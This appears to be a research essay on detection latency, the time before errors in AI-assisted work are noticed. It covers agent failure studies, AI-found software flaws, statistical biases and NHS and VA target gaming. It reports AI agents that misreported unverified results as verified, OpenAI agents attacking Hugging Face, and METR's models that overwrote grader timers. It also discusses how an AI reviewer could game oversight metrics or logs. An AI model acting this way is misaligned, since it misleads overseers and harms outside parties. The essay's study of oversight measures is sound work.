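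The first sign of an error often came long before anyone recognised the problem. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. Something raised an alarm in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

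The study shows that it is hard to date an error's onset, even with a complete log. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. An AI annotator, whose records no human checked, put the origin of the failure at the same step in 40 of them, earlier in 37 and later in 11. Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since the step whose correction would have saved the run may come after the first wrong assumption. An organisation with patchier logs would find it harder still to agree on when an error began. The study doesn't measure human detection, because the runs contained no people, and it mentions detection delay only as something that others should measure.

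*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Its 619 labelled failures became evident a median of 17 steps after their cause, and in about 60% of cases the first evidence appeared at the final step. This complicates the argument of Mitchell and her co-authors that people have to supervise agents as they work, because in such cases a person watching the earlier steps might see nothing wrong. But the earlier evidence in the 95 team runs was often a small contradiction between two messages, and a study that dated errors from the first explicit evidence could have missed such contradictions.

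These delays last a few steps of a run, while the latency argument concerns months of ordinary work. An agent's slowness to notice its own mistake matters to that argument only if nobody checks the agent's work.

### How people found the errors

A few studies record how errors were discovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in a single AI agent system in everyday use. Tests or the next run tended to reveal faults in the code quickly. The failures that lasted for weeks were in places that no test covered, such as how the system was installed or the programs that monitored other monitors. Finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it, compared with about four times as long in the payroll example.

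People found roughly 70% of these failures by reading what the system had sent them. Some of these discoveries came from a weekly checking routine, and others from mild harm, such as an expected report not arriving. The shares are rough estimates. Unit tests appear to have found almost nothing because any error they caught was, by definition, not silent. This is the closest thing to a record of how long errors in AI work go undetected and how they are found, but it covers one system and has no earlier period for comparison.

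*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected public incidents that involved AI. In 19 of the 36 verified incidents, no monitoring alert went off, and the failure came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Average detection times ranged from minutes or hours for infrastructure failures to months for one class of silent failure. The paper groups audits, which find failures internally, with complaints, which usually mean that harm has occurred, so its figures don't show what share of failures were discovered through harm. It also selected incidents for documented harm, which excludes errors that staff caught before they hurt anyone.

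The same selection affects the incident count by Wang and colleagues. In 114 of their 152 cases of unnoticed errors, the error was in finished work that looked correct. In the other 38, the agent kept acting on a false picture of the situation. They classify another 60 incidents as cases where people saw the problem too late to stop its immediate effects. In 54 of those, the agent handed back control only after it had started or finished the action that mattered. People might have detected the problem quickly in these cases, but they could no longer correct it.

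Records of successful teamwork have the reverse bias, because they list only errors that somebody caught and can't show how many got past everyone. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) logged who introduced and who caught each error in three experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that the paper calls "cogs". These low percentages don't mean that the person was a poor checker, because the agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense, which the agents might otherwise have missed.

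In the best-known incident of 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI's detection latency was nine days, counted from the first day of the attack, and the attack was public knowledge for the last four.

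Nine days would be a short latency in most of the records above, and it is less than Mandiant's median of 14 days for computer intrusions in 2025. How the problem was discovered is more worrying than the latency, because an outside organisation first had to suffer an attack and announce it. But an attack on a company with its own security staff is among the easiest kinds of harm to notice, so nine days is a poor guide to how long a wrong figure in an AI-written report would go undetected.

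### The missing series

No published series appears to track detection latency for AI-caused errors from year to year, as Mandiant's figures, though flawed, have done in computer security for fifteen years. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies from January 2020 to June 2026. It covered what kinds of bugs occur, which AI systems produce them and how developers can prevent or repair them, but not how long the bugs lasted or who found them.

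Their background reading includes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers that gives a clue about which errors might last. Most respondents found the common patterns of AI bug easy to identify. The difficult ones were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and unusual cases that the code left out. These resemble the payroll error more than an unused variable, and automated tools like those that Liu and colleagues ran are poorly suited to finding them. A series based on such tools could therefore show steady improvement while missing the errors that take longest to surface.

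*When Errors Become Narratives* proposes that people who run AI agents publish how long the agents' silent failures last, as percentiles rather than a single average. Percentiles would suit this data because a system that finds most failures within a day and a few after several months can have the same average as one that finds every failure after a week or two.

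## What else can make errors take longer to surface?

Suppose a company did publish such a series, and the median latency of its errors rose from 20 days to 60 in a year. Weaker checking could explain the rise, but so could chance, a search through old work, a good new check, a broader definition of an error or a move to longer projects. Some of these would be good news, so the company would need to know the cause before drawing any conclusion about control.

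### Chance and very long cases

Suppose a company finds 21 errors in a year. Twenty took 30 days to find and one took six years. The mean latency is 133 days and the median is 30. No error took close to 133 days to find, and the six-year error accounts for almost four-fifths of the total latency.

If each error has a 1 in 21 chance of lasting six years, the mean detection time will vary widely from year to year even if the checking never changes. In about 36% of years the company finds no six-year error, and the mean is 30 days. In about 38% it finds exactly one, and the mean is 133 days. In the remaining quarter or so it finds at least two, and the mean is 236 days or more.

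The median would stay at 30 days in nearly all of these years, but it would also stay at 30 if six-year errors became five times as common. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the latencies and converts the result back into days, is a compromise, and here it is 37 days.

Software companies have the same trouble with the average time they take to resolve an outage. In 2021 the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested this average in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, using incident records from three companies he labelled A, B and C. His simulation repeatedly drew two random groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the averages. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* reports that the shortened group still had the longer average in 38% of the runs for Company A, 40% for B and 20% for C. Company C had by far the most incidents, 609 in 2019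 compared with 173 for A and 103 for B.

Courtney Nash, who collects public reports of software failures, repeated the test on about 7,000 incidents. The measured change went the wrong way about a third of the time (Nash 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*). She also found almost no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. One company's bad quarter came largely from 116 hours its staff spent updating logs, which did not worry them much. She concludes that companies should stop relying on the average and study individual incidents instead.

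In *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff thinks this goes too far, and simulates how many incidents a company would need to detect a real change using the geometric mean and a standard significance test. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after, the test detected a 10% reduction about 8% of the time and a 50% reduction about 97% of the time. Detecting the 10% reduction reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each group, or 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. Eighty such companies could collect as much in one year, which is a good reason to pool records.

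These tests concern how long outages last, which depends partly on repair, but the same arithmetic applies to detection latency. A tripling from 20 days to 60 is much easier to detect than a 10% change. In jabenninghoff's simulation, the middle 90% of incidents lasted between 9 minutes and about 9 hours. If detection latencies varied by the same factor, about 20 errors in each period would be enough to detect a tripling four times out of five. They probably vary much more. If the middle 90% ranged from a day to ten years, the company would need about 80 errors in each period. Many teams don't record that many in a year, and for them a tripled median is a reason to collect more data.

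### Searches that uncover old errors

OpenSSL is a software library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers announced 12 previously unknown security flaws. The security company AISLE, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, found all 12 with its AI system. Some dated from 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. AISLE has a commercial interest in the story, but OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits its researchers, along with a researcher from another organisation for at least one of the flaws.

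In April Anthropic reported similar finds by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash OpenBSD machines remotely. About a thousand runs of the model, costing under $20,000 in total, found this flaw and several dozen others.

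A chart of latency by date of discovery would look much worse in the year a project ran such a search, even though the search made the project safer. The 27-year-old flaw was missing from the chart until the search found it, and then it added a latency of 27 years. The project was safer because it had fewer undetected errors and because people found the flaws by looking for them instead of through an attack.

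The OpenBSD flaw's 27-year latency still shows a weakness in how reviewers checked that code from 1998 onwards, but it does not show that they got worse in 2026.

Curl, a widely used data transfer program, has the best public record of how such searches affect latency. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, traces every security flaw back to the first release that contained it. Twice in 2026, a newly reported flaw was the oldest yet found in curl. Stenberg announced the first, which had existed for 24.97 years. AISLE then found one that had been there since 22 March 2001, more than 25 years.

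Even so, Stenberg gave the average age of a curl flaw as about eight years in both 2025 and 2026. One reason is that ordinary searches were already finding very old flaws. Another is that the average covers every flaw ever found, and the total rose from 167 in July 2025 to 215 by September 2026. If the 48 new flaws had averaged ten years, the overall average would have risen only to about 8.4. An organisation can see the effect of a search more clearly by looking at each year's finds separately.

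Interpreting latency also requires a record of how hard people were searching. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's statement in May that security reports were reaching curl at four to five times the 2024 rate, and that most were credible and detailed. Search effort can also fall. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vibe Coding* how worthless AI-written reports had earlier driven Stenberg to close curl's bug bounty programme after six years. If search effort varies like this, the latency of discovered errors will change even when the code and its reviewers stay the same.

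### Changes in what gets counted

AISLE's system also found six problems in unreleased OpenSSL code. According to AISLE, the maintainers fixed all six before release, and none got a public vulnerability number. Public records of OpenSSL's flaws therefore leave out these six short-lived problems but include flaws that survived for 20 years.

Better early checks can raise latency when people count only the errors that escape, because the checks tend to catch the easy errors and leave the hard ones. Training can have the same effect when it removes only the errors that raters notice. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about heavily audited software, where almost all the trivial bugs are gone and the remaining ones are hard to find almost by definition. The remedy is to also record errors caught before release, with a latency close to zero.

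Wider reporting rules also change the count. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), Stenberg writes that twenty years earlier, people reported only curl's most serious security flaws. Developers fixed many smaller ones silently as ordinary bugs, and the first flaw rated "low" dates from 2006. Almost half of the flaws reported by 2025 were rated medium. Stenberg attributes the change to greater awareness of security and, more recently, to cash rewards.

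Recording minor errors as well as serious ones will tend to raise latency, because minor errors do less damage and fewer people complain about them. Suppose the insurer has been recording only errors that cost customers money, which take 20 days to find on average. It then starts recording misleading wording too, and finds just as many of those errors, which take 100 days on average. Mean latency rises from 20 days to 60, although nobody has become slower at finding anything. The insurer can check for this by looking at only the costly errors in the new records and seeing whether they still take 20 days to find.

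A new rule that requires staff to record errors can also shorten measured latency, if they used to fix small errors within hours without recording them. Even specialists can publish a series with a break in it, and Mandiant's 2025 figure for detection by outsiders is an example.

### Longer projects and rare conditions

Some errors can't be found until a project reaches a certain stage. Suppose an engineering firm finds most of its design errors two-thirds of the way through a job, when separate teams put their parts together. When its typical job lasted 30 days, it found most errors after about 20. If it uses AI to take on 90-day jobs, it will find them after about 60, even though its staff are as good at spotting errors as before. Latency as a share of project length stays the same.

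This is only partly reassuring, because an error that lasts 60 days has more work built on it than one that lasts 20, and correcting it may mean redoing two months of design. The firm may still be able to evaluate work as well as before but have less control over it, because it now learns of mistakes when they are harder to undo. It could respond by putting parts together earlier.

An error can also have no effect until an unusual event. Suppose the care-home company starts using a faulty rule for leap-day pay on 1 March 2024. Nobody can be underpaid until 2028. If a worker notices the error on the first affected payslip, the latency is four years, even though she could not have noticed sooner. In the original payroll case, by contrast, the company had the evidence for 84 days before anyone recognised it. Counting the times an error could have appeared, as well as the days, separates these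 two cases.

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video-processing library used by many online services, needed a much rarer event to trigger it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices, numbers them from zero, and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The table used the number 65,535 to mark a part that belonged to no slice. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the mark never matched a real slice number. But an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which would be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty position as a real neighbour and write data outside the memory set aside for it.

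Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More such tests would have helped little unless one happened to contain a frame with that many slices. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

The original mistake dates from 2003, but it became a security flaw only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. The latency is therefore 23 or 16 years, depending on which date counts as the onset.

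An error with a rare trigger can go a long time without causing the harm that would reveal it, but that doesn't fully excuse the reviewers who missed it. Someone who read the 29 February rule carefully, or ran the payroll with a false date, could have found the mistake in 2024. If errors like this are lasting longer, it would help to find out whether anyone tests for rare conditions.

### Grouping by onset and by discovery

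If a search in 2026 uncovers an error from 2021, a company that groups errors by date of discovery counts the five-year delay under 2026, even though its checks first missed the error in 2021. Grouping errors by date of onset counts the delay under 2021. Only grouping by onset can show whether errors made recently are lasting longer than errors made earlier.

Discovery dates also mislead in a less obvious way, because no error can be older than the project that contains it. Imagine a software project that gains the same number of errors every year and has the same chance of finding each one, so that errors last ten years on average. In year $T$ of the project, the mean latency of the errors it finds is

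$$10 - \frac{T}{e^{T/10}-1}$$

years. The table compares this with the true average.

| Age of the project | Mean latency of errors found that year | True mean latency of errors made that year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 4.2 years | 10 years |
| 25 years | 7.8 years | 10 years |

Latency measured by discovery date more than triples in 20 years, although the checking never changes. The same would happen over a shorter period at a company that began using AI in 2024. In its first year it could not have found any AI error more than a year old, so some growth in latency since then was inevitable.

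Onset grouping avoids this problem but requires a long wait. Stenberg counts how many of the flaws known today were present in each past release of curl. The release from the end of 2013 contained 87, though nobody knew that at the time. Serious flaws become rarer in releases from about 2017, and Stenberg thinks this may be because the project began testing curl with large amounts of random input that year. But half of curl's flaws take six years or more to find, so he expects the results for at least the last 6 to 10 years to change. Recent groups look better than they are because their slowest errors have not been found yet, a bias known as right truncation. A fair comparison follows every group for the same length of time.

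Pauses in reporting also distort discovery dates. Stenberg (2026) reports that curl's maintainers, worn out by the flood of reports, refused to accept any during July 2026, so flaws that people would have reported that month had to wait until August or later. A month's delay hardly matters when the average flaw is eight years old, but at a company that usually finds errors within 20 days, it could more than double the latency of the errors it affected.

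The date in a public record may be when an error was fixed rather than when it was discovered. Stenberg, for example, plots each flaw by the date of its fix. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people were checking the reports before sending them on. If later records use fix dates, they will include this delay in the latency and make detection look slower than it was.

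### Telling the causes apart

Four observations help to distinguish these causes. In the table, an error is "found late" if it took more than 30 days to find. The catch rate is the share of deliberately planted errors that the company's checks find. The table assumes that the amount of work stays the same.

| Cause | Latency by onset group | Number of errors found late | Share found through harm | Catch rate on planted errors |
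|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker evaluation | Rises from one group to the next | Rises | Usually rises | Falls |
| Chance | Jumps without a trend | Changes by a few | No steady change | No steady change |
| Search of old work | Long for old groups, steady or shorter for new ones | Jumps, then falls | Falls | Steady or higher |
| Better early checks | Longer among errors that escape, shorter if early catches count | Steady or lower | Can rise even if the number falls | Rises |
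| Wider reporting rules | Jumps for errors recorded under the new rule | Jumps, then levels off | Can go either way | Steady |
| Longer projects | Rises in days, steady as a share of project length | Rises | Little change | Steady at the same stage of a project |
| More errors with rare triggers | Rises because of a few very long cases | Rises slightly | Usually rises | Steady for ordinary errors, low for rare ones |

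Weaker evaluation is the only cause in the table that lowers the catch rate on ordinary planted errors. This makes the catch rate the most useful of the four observations, provided that the planted errors stay equally difficult from year to year and reviewers can't recognise them as tests.

Suppose a city council, a software firm and a payroll supplier each found 100 errors in 2025. At each, the median detection latency was 20 days, 30 errors took more than 30 days to find, and 20 were found because they caused harm. Each also caught 60% of planted errors. In 2026 the median latency rose to 60 days at all three.

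| 2026 | City council | Software firm | Payroll supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Median latency of all errors found | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Median latency of errors that began in January to March | 58 days | 19 days | 60 days |
| Errors found late | 70 | 90 | 26 |
| Share found through harm | 55% | 13% | 35% |
| Catch rate on planted errors | 35% | 70% | 85% |

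The council's case fits the argument that longer detection latency is a sign of gradual loss of control. New errors go undetected for longer than they did a year earlier, more of them harm residents before they are found, and staff miss most of the errors planted to test them. Having staff review old cases without a deadline would show whether they lack the time or the ability to find errors.

The software firm ran an AI search through its old code and found 60 errors, all more than 60 days old. Its other 100 errors looked much like those of 2025. The number of errors found through harm stayed at 20, and their share fell only because the search had raised the total.

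The payroll supplier looks worse than it is because it introduced an automated check before each new rule goes live. The check stopped 60 errors that people would otherwise have found within 60 days, so the errors that still got through were mostly hard to find. The share of errors found through harm rose from 20% to 35%, but the number fell from 20 to 14. If the supplier counted the 60 stopped errors as found on day zero, its median latency would be zero.

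Real organisations will often have several causes at once. If the software firm's reviewers had become less careful during the search, the number of errors found through harm might have risen from 20 to 30. Their share of all errors found would still have fallen slightly, from 20% to 19%, because the search added 60 old errors to the total. The firm should therefore report errors found by a special search separately from those found by its everyday checks.

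The payroll supplier's staff could also be getting worse at finding errors, because they now see few easy ones and may lose practice or assume that the automated check has caught everything. The 85% catch rate wouldn't reveal this if the automated check had found most of the planted errors. To test the staff, the supplier would have to plant errors after the automated check and before a person reads the rule.

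## Can detection latency look healthy while evaluation fails?

Detection latency can rise when nothing is wrong with the checking, as it did at the software firm and the payroll supplier. It can also hold steady or fall while people get worse at judging work, partly because of how errors enter the count and partly because people who are rewarded for short latency find ways to produce it.

### Errors that nobody finds

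Latency can be recorded only for errors that somebody finds. Suppose the insurer sends 100 letters with an error each month. Staff find 60 after about 10 days and never find the other 40, so the recorded latency is 10 days. If staff then stop opening customers' files and find only 20 errors, again after about 10 days, the recorded latency is still 10 days, although 80 letters a month now mislead customers permanently. The two-rate model does not capture this problem because it assumes that every error has some chance of being found.

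To estimate how many errors it is missing, an organisation can borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For errors, two reviewers check the same work separately. If the second reviewer finds half of the errors the first found, she has probably found about half of all the errors.

The estimate depends on reviewers finding errors independently. In Song's experiment, two AI models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common. The capture-recapture method used to count fish puts the total at 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, but Song had planted 150. Reviewers often miss the same errors, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

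### The delay in the measure itself

Even errors that people do find enter the figures late. At the company whose review rate fell from 0.9 to 0.1 a month while its harm rate stayed at 0.1, the true mean latency of new errors immediately jumped from 1 month to 5. But the errors people found a month after the change had an average latency of only 1.2 months. The average reached 2.5 months after five months and 4.0 after a year. It rose gradually because an error made after the change can't have gone undetected for five months until five months have passed.

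The more detection slows, the longer the measured average takes to reflect it. If the true mean had risen much further, to 50 months, the errors found a year later would still have taken only about 6 months to find on average. That is close to the 4.0 months in the milder case, so a manager would have difficulty telling a serious decline from a disastrous one.

### Why recent work looks better than it is

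Grouping errors by onset avoids this delay but runs into right truncation. Suppose many errors enter the work in the same week and surface at a constant rate, after 12 months on average. After three months people have found $1 - e^{-3/12}$ of them, or about 22%. The mean latency of those errors, in months, is

$$12 - \frac{3}{e^{3/12}-1} \approx 1.4$$

which is about an eighth of the true figure. Any error found by then must have taken less than three months, so the average falls near the middle of that period whatever the true latency is.

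| True mean latency | Found within 3 months | Their mean latency | Found within 12 months | Their mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 39% | 1.4 months | 86% | 4.1 months |
| 12 months | 22% | 1.4 months | 63% | 5.0 months |
| 24 months | 12% | 1.5 months | 39% | 5.5 months |

After three months, the measured latency is nearly the same for work whose errors last six months as for work whose errors last two years. The share of errors found is much more informative, but an organisation can calculate it only if it knows how many errors there were.

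Epidemiologists have the same difficulty estimating the time between infection and symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for COVID-19 in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days when corrected for truncation. The correction also raised the quarantine length estimated to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

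They also describe a bias that affects figures grouped by date of discovery. When cases are increasing, an unusually large share of newly noticed infections are recent, so delays look short. The same would happen with errors at a company whose output is growing. If errors increase by 9% a month, as the volume of code did at the firm He and colleagues studied, and last 12 months on average, the errors found each month will have a mean latency of about 6 months. This underestimate lasts as long as the growth does.

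Nowcasting corrects recent counts by using past reporting delays to estimate how many cases have yet to appear. According to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, most health surveillance systems that could use it still show uncorrected data or cut off the latest part of the series. For errors in AI-assisted work, nowcasting would assume that new errors take as long to surface as old ones did. If latency is rising, the correction will be too small.

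Linux kernel bugs illustrate how hard it is to compare detection latency fairly across years. Kernel developers often tag a fix with the change that introduced the bug, which gives the dates of both. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 such pairs. Bugs from 2010 had lasted 9.9 years on average and those from 2022 only 0.8 years, but Qu warns that later discoveries may raise the 2022 figure. She considers the share found within one year a fairer measure, and it rose from 0% for 2010 to 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022.

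This measure has problems too. The 0% is probably an artefact, because kernel developers didn't use the tag widely until about 2014, so few bugs fixed in 2011 would carry one. The 69% is a share of the 2022 bugs found so far, and it will fall to 54% if another 3,000 are found later. Kernel developers may well have become better at finding bugs, since they now have much better automated tests, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

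### Goodhart's law

These distortions can occur without anyone manipulating anything, and rewards add another kind. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly, to mean that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for changing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

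Regressional Goodhart occurs even when everyone is honest, because every imperfect measure includes some noise and choosing the best score partly selects for luck. If the insurer gives a bonus to whichever of 20 equally good review teams has the shortest latency, it will reward the team that happened to get errors that were easy to detect that year.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among companies with latencies of 20 to 60 days, a shorter latency probably reflects better checking. But if developers train an AI reviewer until its average latency is ten minutes, it may learn to look only for errors that are obvious on the page, such as a misspelt name, and ignore those that require checking the customer's file.

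In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters test scores, which raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Similarly, a manager who decides that an error begins on the day a customer complains can lower measured latency without finding errors any sooner.

Adversarial Goodhart happens when people with their own goals game a metric. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a reviewer who earns a bonus for finding errors quickly could leave a few obvious mistakes in a draft and find them the next morning.

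El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a measure is useless or damages the goal depends on how often the gap between the two is extremely large. When very large gaps are relatively common, pushing the measure further can do harm. Optimising detection latency looks like it could be harmful in this way, because a few errors can stay hidden for decades, but nobody has tested this.

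### Five ways to shorten the figure

Suppose the insurer finds 100 errors a year, 60 easy ones after 10 days and 40 hard ones after 100 days, so its mean latency is 46 days. The table shows what happens if the insurer starts to reward short latency and its staff respond in different ways.

| Response | What changes in the records | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|
| Redating onset | Staff count hard errors from the first complaint, 30 days before recognition | 18 days |
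| Narrowing the definition | Staff log 30 hard errors as "wording preferences" | 23 days |
| Hunting easy errors | Staff find 100 more easy errors, while hard ones now take 130 days | 34 days |
| Discouraging reports | Half the customers with hard errors give up before anyone logs them | 33 days |
| Settling quietly | Staff pay off ten customers and log nothing | 40 days |

Nobody recognises a hard error sooner in any of these cases. Searching for easy errors even makes hard ones last longer, although it breaks no rules and the extra 100 corrections have some value.

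The kernel data suggest that judging developers by latency could give them a strong incentive to look for easy errors. According to Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up to Qu's analysis, bugs fixed by their original author had lasted 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for bugs fixed by somebody else. A ranking by latency would favour developers who fix their own recent work over those who find other people's old mistakes.

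Tying bonuses to average detection latency would punish people for finding old errors, since each one raises the average. A reviewer at the insurer who finds a mistake from three years ago would have a financial reason not to report it.

### Waiting times in England and the United States

Rewards for short hospital waits produced most of these responses. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

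Reported performance improved sharply. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a first planned admission to hospital, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But inspectors, auditors and patients gave a less positive account.

- Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to just under eight minutes. Trusts also disagreed about when to start the clock and about what counted as life-threatening, a category that ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%.
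- Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. In 2004–05 the official success rate was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours there.
- Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and three of them had done so for about three years or more. In five of the nine, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders.
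- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed the figures. They also warn that gaming can spread, because honest managers learn that accurate reporting can lower their star ratings.

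The clearest case of redating comes from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which aimed to see patients within 14 days and based part of managers' and staff members' pay on waiting times. Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014) reported investigators' finding that 226 sampled veterans had waited 115 days on average for a first appointment, while the Phoenix hospital had reported 24. Associated Press (2014) added that another 1,700 were waiting but were not on the electronic list. These veterans did not affect the reported average, just as undetected errors do not affect average detection latency.

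The Department of Veterans Affairs measured waits from the date a patient wanted to be seen. *Wait-Time Manipulation Revealed at Southern Arizona VA*, a summary of an official investigation by the campaign group Concerned Veterans for America, states that schedulers at one clinic entered the appointment date as the desired date for 76% of more than 5,000 routine appointments, which made the official wait for each of those appointments zero days.

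### Software and AI

No one seems to have published comparable figures for a company that rewarded short detection latency in AI-assisted work. The evidence from software operations is mostly practitioners' experience. Great Circle (2026), a consultancy, warns that engineers given a target for incident recovery time will close incidents early. In their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025), two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, make a similar complaint about perverse incentives. Neither source provides data on how often this happens.

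In security monitoring, detection time can look short just because the definition starts counting late. Rapid7, a security company, bases "mean time to detect" on how long an intrusion went unnoticed. Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* uses the same name for the time between an automated alert and an analyst opening it, and classes under 15 minutes as the best level. That definition is sensible for managing a queue of alerts, but if an intruder had been in the network for 111 days before the alert and an analyst opened it after ten minutes, the detection time would be ten minutes.

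AI systems can manipulate a timing measure more directly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that altered tests or scoring code, or obtained the answers used to check their work. When METR asked for a faster program, models overwrote the grader's timer or copied its answer in 6 of 24 runs. METR's tasks used the leading models of mid-2025 and did not involve detection latency. But an AI agent rewarded for finding errors quickly would have the same opportunity to cheat if it could edit the log of when the errors began.

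### Remedies for gaming

The simplest remedy is to keep latency out of pay and promotion. Removing bonuses may not be enough, because NHS managers also feared public embarrassment, and a chart that ranks teams would have a similar effect. Bevan and Hood illustrate the advantage of unrewarded data with the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on deaths could have identified him in 1988, using records he made without expecting such a check. If he had known about it, he would probably have kept his numbers below the threshold.

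The obvious objection is that people neglect a figure nobody is rewarded for. The NHS comparison supports this, since reported waits in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland mostly did not improve. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the LSE, had no doubt that targets had worked in England. Some of the gain looks real, because the share of surveyed emergency patients who reported waits under four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later.

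The objection is weaker for detection latency. A hospital that wants shorter waits has at least one honest way to get them, because it knows who is waiting and can treat them. A company doesn't know which errors it has yet to find, and each old one it discovers makes its latency worse. A better compromise is to reward the work that produces the figure. The insurer could require a team to re-examine 50 old letters every month and judge the team on how thoroughly it did so, whatever it found. A named director could also have to explain any large change in latency to the board. This would keep people's attention on latency without rewarding them for shortening it, though nobody appears to have tested the arrangement.

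Detection latency is harder to falsify when the date an error was introduced comes from an independent source. In the Linux kernel, that date comes from the project's history, so the person who fixes a bug can't simply choose it. But only about 28% of commits that mention a fix carry the tag identifying the faulty change. An office could have someone outside the team date a random sample of its errors from document histories and compare the results with the log. That would reveal errors whose dates had been changed, but not errors that staff never logged.

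The company can pair latency with how each error was discovered and the share of planted errors that were caught. Because it knows how many errors it planted, the ones nobody finds lower that share. Giving every test the same period, such as 30 days, avoids truncation. The company can also submit planted complaints to see whether the help desk logs them. Bevan and Hood recommend random checks and visits because people find it harder to prepare for a test they can't predict, and because staff often tip off inspectors who visit in person.

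The catch rate for planted errors can become a target too. Reviewers who learn what these errors look like will search for them, and AI reviewers may do so more thoroughly than people. The models in METR's tests looked for the answers, so a company that plants errors for AI reviewers would have to store the list where they can't read it.

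## Does slower detection warn of collapse, as slower recovery can in physics and ecology?

Some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a sudden collapse. Physicists and ecologists call this critical slowing down, and researchers have looked for it in lakes, beehives and the brains of people with epilepsy. If detection latency behaved the same way, a rise could warn an organisation that its checking was about to collapse. But the comparison depends on conditions that nobody seems to have tested in a real organisation.

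### Recovery near a tipping point

The standard example is a single equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = m - x^2$$

where $x$ is the state of a system, $m$ describes the conditions around it, and the left-hand side is the speed at which $x$ changes. When $m$ is 1, the system can rest at $x = 1$, because $1 - 1^2 = 0$. If a disturbance pushes $x$ up to 1.1, its speed becomes $1 - 1.21 = -0.21$, so it falls back. If $x$ drops to 0.9, its speed becomes $+0.19$, so it rises again. This feedback holds the system in place.

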